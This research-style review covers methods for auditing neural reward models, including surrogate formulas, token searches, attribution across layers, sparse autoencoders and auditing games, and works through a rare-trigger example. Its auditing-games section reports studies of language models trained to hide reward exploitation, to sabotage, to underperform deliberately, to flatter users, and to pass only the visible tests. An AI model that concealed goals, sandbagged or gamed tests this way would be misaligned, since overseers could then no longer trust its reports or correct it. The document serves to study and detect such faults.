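Few researchers have published surrogates for reward models. In its review of earlier work, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites one attempt, by Russell and Santos in 2019, to imitate a neural reward function with a decision tree.

The closest work on chatbots fits a formula to people's choices instead of a network's scores. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features that distinguish the two replies in a pair, and a language model to describe each feature. It fitted a logistic regression on these features to the choices in seven datasets. On average, four of the 32 features were active for each pair.

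This formula correctly ranked 67% of random pairs of cases with opposite outcomes, compared with 77% for a neural reward model and 50% for guessing. Its improvement over guessing was therefore about two thirds of the network's. That is a good result for such a small formula, but it doesn't show how closely the formula matches the network, because both predict people's choices and they could be right about different pairs.

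The weights in such a formula can also be misleading. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fitted a similar regression to language models' choices between names and between numbers. It warns that the regression can shift weight between correlated features, as in the example of accuracy and completeness.

### A formula that misses one reply in 10,000

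Even a formula with very high fidelity can miss what matters most in training. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a formula reproduces them exactly except that it misses a trigger, such as an odd phrase, that appears in one reply in 10,000 and adds 10 to the score. The trigger is unrelated to the reply's other qualities.

The trigger adds about $10^2 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$ to the variance of the scores, so the formula has an $R^2$ of

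$$1 - \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.99.$$

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or 63%. Without the trigger, the best of 10,000 replies scores about 3.9, while a reply with the trigger scores about 10, so if any reply contains the trigger, the developer will almost certainly keep one that does.

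| Replies to choose from | Chance that the winner contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% |

An auditor who checked the formula on 1,000 fresh replies would usually find no error, because 90% of samples of that size don't contain the trigger. The auditor would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Training can amplify the trigger in the same way. Developers often penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that ideal training of this kind multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, up to a constant, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of training. If $\beta = 1$, the trigger multiplies a reply's odds by $e^{10}$, or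 about 22,000, and its frequency rises from 0.01% to 69%. The same training raises the rest of the score by only 1 standard deviation on average. If $\beta = 0.5$, the trigger appears in 1.5% of replies, so a test after mild training could miss a problem that stronger training would make obvious.

The formula would be much more useful if its errors were small and spread evenly. Suppose each score differs from the formula by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The $R^2$ is again 0.99, but the best of 10,000 replies scores about 3.87 and the formula gives it 3.83 on average. When the scores and errors are both normal, the formula accounts for a share of the winner's score equal to its $R^2$. An auditor therefore needs to know the largest errors as well as the average error, especially among the replies that the network scores highest.

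### Using a surrogate to suggest tests

Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to this example, because the reader of an imperfect surrogate doesn't know where it is wrong. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) make a similar point about Russell and Santos's decision tree. They prefer to examine the reward function itself because it may have faults that a simplified model leaves out.

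A surrogate can still suggest what to test, as long as the auditor runs the test on the original. If a formula gives apologies a positive weight, the auditor can add an apology to a hundred replies and see whether the network's scores rise. If the formula is wrong, the auditor wastes some time but doesn't reach a wrong conclusion. The formula's errors are useful too. An auditor who generates many replies and examines those where the network's score is far above the formula's could find the trigger without guessing it in advance.

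Movva and colleagues used their formula to improve preference data. It showed that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against replies that refused a request, which sometimes meant voting for harmful content. The researchers relabelled the examples where the refusal feature was strongest. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2 without lowering overall performance, even though the formula accounted for only part of people's choices.

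The surrogate's silence is less informative. If no term mentions flattery, the network may ignore flattery, or the auditor may not have measured it.

### Testing a network with chosen inputs

Michaud and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal that could appear in either of two corners. They trained a neural reward function to reproduce the true reward, which was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They expected the learned function to be unusually accurate because they trained it on the true reward instead of noisy human data.

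They first calculated how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel in the pictures before and after a move. The true rule compares the goal's position before the move with the agent's position afterwards, but the network mostly responded to the picture after the move. They therefore suspected that it used a simpler rule and gave 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the agent covers the goal when it gets there.

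The researchers tested the rule suggested by the sensitivity map on pictures that could not occur in training, and the results confirmed it. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they included two goals, one of which the agent had reached, it gave a reward close to 0.

Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals, where the network's scores were wrong but still rewarded the right behaviour. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that made the goals disappear, because the agent would be rewarded for seeking that object. An auditor can therefore confirm exactly what a network rewards without knowing whether it will cause bad behaviour.

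In the Atari game Seaquest, the same researchers found that the network relied mainly on the score on the screen. It could detect points from changes in the digits, without learning anything about the game.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

There are too many possible texts to test by hand, but an auditor can test all the shortest ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 in models built on Meta's Llama 3.

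One reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and another from the same developer put "freedom" first. More worryingly, both put words for minority groups near the bottom, alongside slurs and words for violence in one model and fragments of computer code in the other. The researchers suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in the rejected replies used for training.

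They also compared the models with people who had ranked about 7,500 things and concepts on a website. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. A model's ordering of a pair matched the people's about 65% of the time on average, and another model's about 78% of the time. The website's users don't represent the general population, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so some disagreement is unsurprising. But the models also differed from each other, so an auditor can't test one and assume that the results apply to another.

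This search needs only the models' scores, and it covers every one-token answer to the prompt, however rare. It scales poorly to longer answers, since testing every pair of Llama 3 tokens would take about 16 billion scores for a single prompt. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise or lower the score. The algorithm found ungrammatical strings with very high scores, but it isn't guaranteed to have found the highest.

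### Refitting on a different base model

The two models that preferred "love" and "freedom" came from the same developer and learned from the same preference data, but they started from different language models. The 2026 study of inherited biases examined this difference more systematically, using words that psychologists associate with individual achievement or with relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower.

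To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the base model. The difference reappeared and was "surprisingly durable" as they added preference data. They also found it in the base language models, before any reward training. On the question about the greatest thing ever, Llama models favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than Gemma models did in all 21 comparisons.

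Refitting a neural reward model to the same preferences can give a different objective if the base model changes. An auditor doesn't have to check for this effect in a weighted sum of features calculated by ordinary code, because it has no base model.

### Splitting a score over the layers

An auditor with access to the weights can also look inside the network. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (4,096 in the models below). In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier words and an MLP processes the result. Both add their outputs to the list. A reward model then takes a weighted sum of the final list.

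Because every component only adds to the list, the reward splits exactly into one share for each:

$$r = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b.$$

Here $h_0$ is the list before the first layer, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the two components of layer $\ell$ add, $w$ holds the weights of the final sum, and $b$ is a constant. The network also rescales the final list by a factor that depends on the reply. The sum is exact only if $w$ includes this factor. A model with 32 layers has 64 components, so the formula for each score is short.

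But a component's share can differ from its effect, meaning how much removing it changes the reward. Suppose layer 1 detects an apology and records it in a part of the list that the final sum ignores. Layer 2 reads this record and adds 3 to the reward. Layer 3 adds 2 if it finds the record but layer 2 has added nothing. The shares are 0, 3 and 0. Removing layer 1 lowers the reward by 3 despite its share of 0, because the other layers then have no record to read. Removing layer 2 lowers it by only 1, because layer 3 then adds 2.

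*reward-lens* compared shares with effects in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM (the model with 19 named scores). The shares came from about 695 preference pairs per model. The last-layer MLP's share was among the ten largest for at least 96% of pairs, which would suggest that the preferences are located there.

The study measured each component's effect by replacing its output for the preferred reply with its output for the rejected one and recording the change in reward. It then ranked the 64 components by share and by effect. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order.

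| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

An auditor who used the shares to find the important components would have done no better than chance, and often worse. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP had the largest share, 5.60, but replacing it barely changed the reward. Replacing the first layer's MLP changed the reward by 30.31. That doesn't mean the first layer encodes the model's preferences, since corrupting its output would disrupt every later layer.

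The evidence is limited. Each correlation in the table comes from a single preference pair, so the averages of −0.256 and −0.027 rest on three pairs per model, not 695. The study has one author and covers two models of the same size, both built on Llama. ArmoRM also has no single set of weights $w$, so by default the library uses the average of its 19 objectives. A larger test would be slow because replacing all the components takes about 30 minutes per pair, or two weeks for 695 pairs on the same processor. Calculating the shares takes about 10 seconds per pair.

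Shares and effects may agree in other settings. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used a sparse regression to find which layers of a small language model accounted for its change after preference training. The regression selected one of 16 layers, the same one where swapping activations between models had the largest effect. The paper tested one pair of models on a small set of examples.

### Finding features that raise the score

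Components are hard to interpret even when an auditor knows which ones matter. Zhang and colleagues built sparse autoencoders into their reward model SARM, but sparse autoencoders can also break down an existing reward model's activity into features. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied them to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, giving about 32,000 features per layer. The method estimates every feature's effect on the score, then removes the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their actual effects.

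Some of the results are easy to understand and clearly undesirable. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Web addresses lowered the score, whether or not they were appropriate. A reader of the post then counted web addresses in the training data and found 940 pairs where only the rejected reply had one, against 199 where only the preferred reply did. The network had learned a real pattern in its training data, but that pattern is a poor rule for scoring replies.

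Removing the features responsible usually closed only part of the gap in scores, so the explanation was incomplete. The analysis also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, from a dataset of about 160,000. Another reader asked whether simply looking at high-scoring replies and editing them would have revealed the same faults. The post doesn't include that comparison, though its author argues that features help isolate which part of an edit changed the score.

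*reward-lens* gives a reason to be careful with named directions inside a network. Adding the library's "confidence" direction to Skywork's activity raised the reward about as much as adding its "hedging" direction. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so the two directions probably share something else that the model rewards.

### Auditing games

None of these studies measures how often auditors find a fault, because nobody knew in advance what faults the networks had. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a system and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to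 identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly, whereas human auditors can play it only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

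The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models but lowered the success rate on those trained most thoroughly to conceal their behaviour.

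The agent sometimes had the right evidence but missed its significance. One model secretly wrote code that passed only the visible tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. People who could read the apartment-price formula had similar difficulty noticing its bad predictions.

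Auditing works better when the target's behavior isn't concealed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

In all these games, auditors examine trained language models, not the reward models used to train them. The games show whether auditors can find bad behaviour after it has developed, which is a different task from finding its cause in the objective beforehand.

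### What each method can answer

The table compares the methods. The processing times come from *reward-lens*, for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate formula | Scores and named features | Thousands of scores and a formula search | What scores highly among ordinary replies |
| Invented inputs | Scores | An auditor's time for each guess | Behaviour outside the data |
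| Token search | Scores | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per prompt | The best and worst one-token answers |
| Sum over layers | Weights | 10 seconds per pair | Which components add to the final score |
| Replacing components | Weights | 30 minutes per pair | Which components the score depends on |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | 8 to 24 hours of training per layer | Features that raise or lower the score |
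| Retraining | Preference data and base models | One training run per comparison | Whether refitting gives the same objective |
| Auditing agent | Conversation with the trained system | About 25,000 tokens per investigation | What behaviour the system learned |

The methods would differ greatly in how likely they are to find the trigger that appears in one reply in 10,000. Token search would find it if it were a single token and the auditor used the right prompt. A sparse autoencoder would probably miss it unless the trigger appeared in the data used to train or examine the features. An auditor who generated 10,000 replies and read the highest-scoring one would find it 63% of the time, without access to the weights. With a short formula, the auditor would see a term for the trigger if it were one of the formula's named quantities.

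None of the methods can determine what the builders intended. The token search came closest by comparing scores with people's rankings, but an auditor would still have to decide whether those rankings were the right standard. The same is true for a symbolic objective. Whether the objective is a formula or a network, predicting behaviour under optimisation requires optimising against it, or at least selecting the replies it scores highest.

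### The missing experiment

Researchers have tested people on formulas and agents on neural networks, but the faults and tasks differed too. To compare the two kinds of objective, they would need to plant the same faults in both and have matched auditors look for them.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* offers a possible starting point. It generates preferences from known reward functions that use some of 30 named features of an aircraft's flight. Researchers could write a set of correct reward functions over such features and introduce one fault into each of several copies, such as a reversed sign, a missing term, a bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly, or a rare trigger. They would then train a neural network to reproduce each formula's scores and check that it had learned the fault too. Otherwise, the network's auditors might be looking for a fault that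 wasn't there.

The researchers would randomly assign auditors with similar experience to the formulas or the networks, and give them all the same written specification and amount of time. A third group could receive the network and a surrogate formula, to test whether the surrogate helped or gave false confidence. Each group would also need some objectives without faults, because otherwise an auditor who reported a problem every time would appear perfect. The researchers would count faults found and false alarms, and could also ask the auditors to predict what a trained agent would do.

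The experiment would unfairly favor formulas if every fault were visible as a term, so it should include sums of neural scores, like ArmoRM's, with some faults in the sum and others in the networks that produce the scores. If auditors found only the faults in the sum, the formula's advantage would depend on how much of the objective was written in the formula rather than computed by the networks.

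If auditors found 50% of the faults in networks and 70% of those in formulas, a study would need about 93 independent audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That would take a lot of expert time, but AI agents could do a version of the study cheaply. *AuditBench* ran 16 investigations for every combination of target and tool. Its results also suggest training the networks in several ways, because tools that helped the agent audit some targets made it worse at auditing others.
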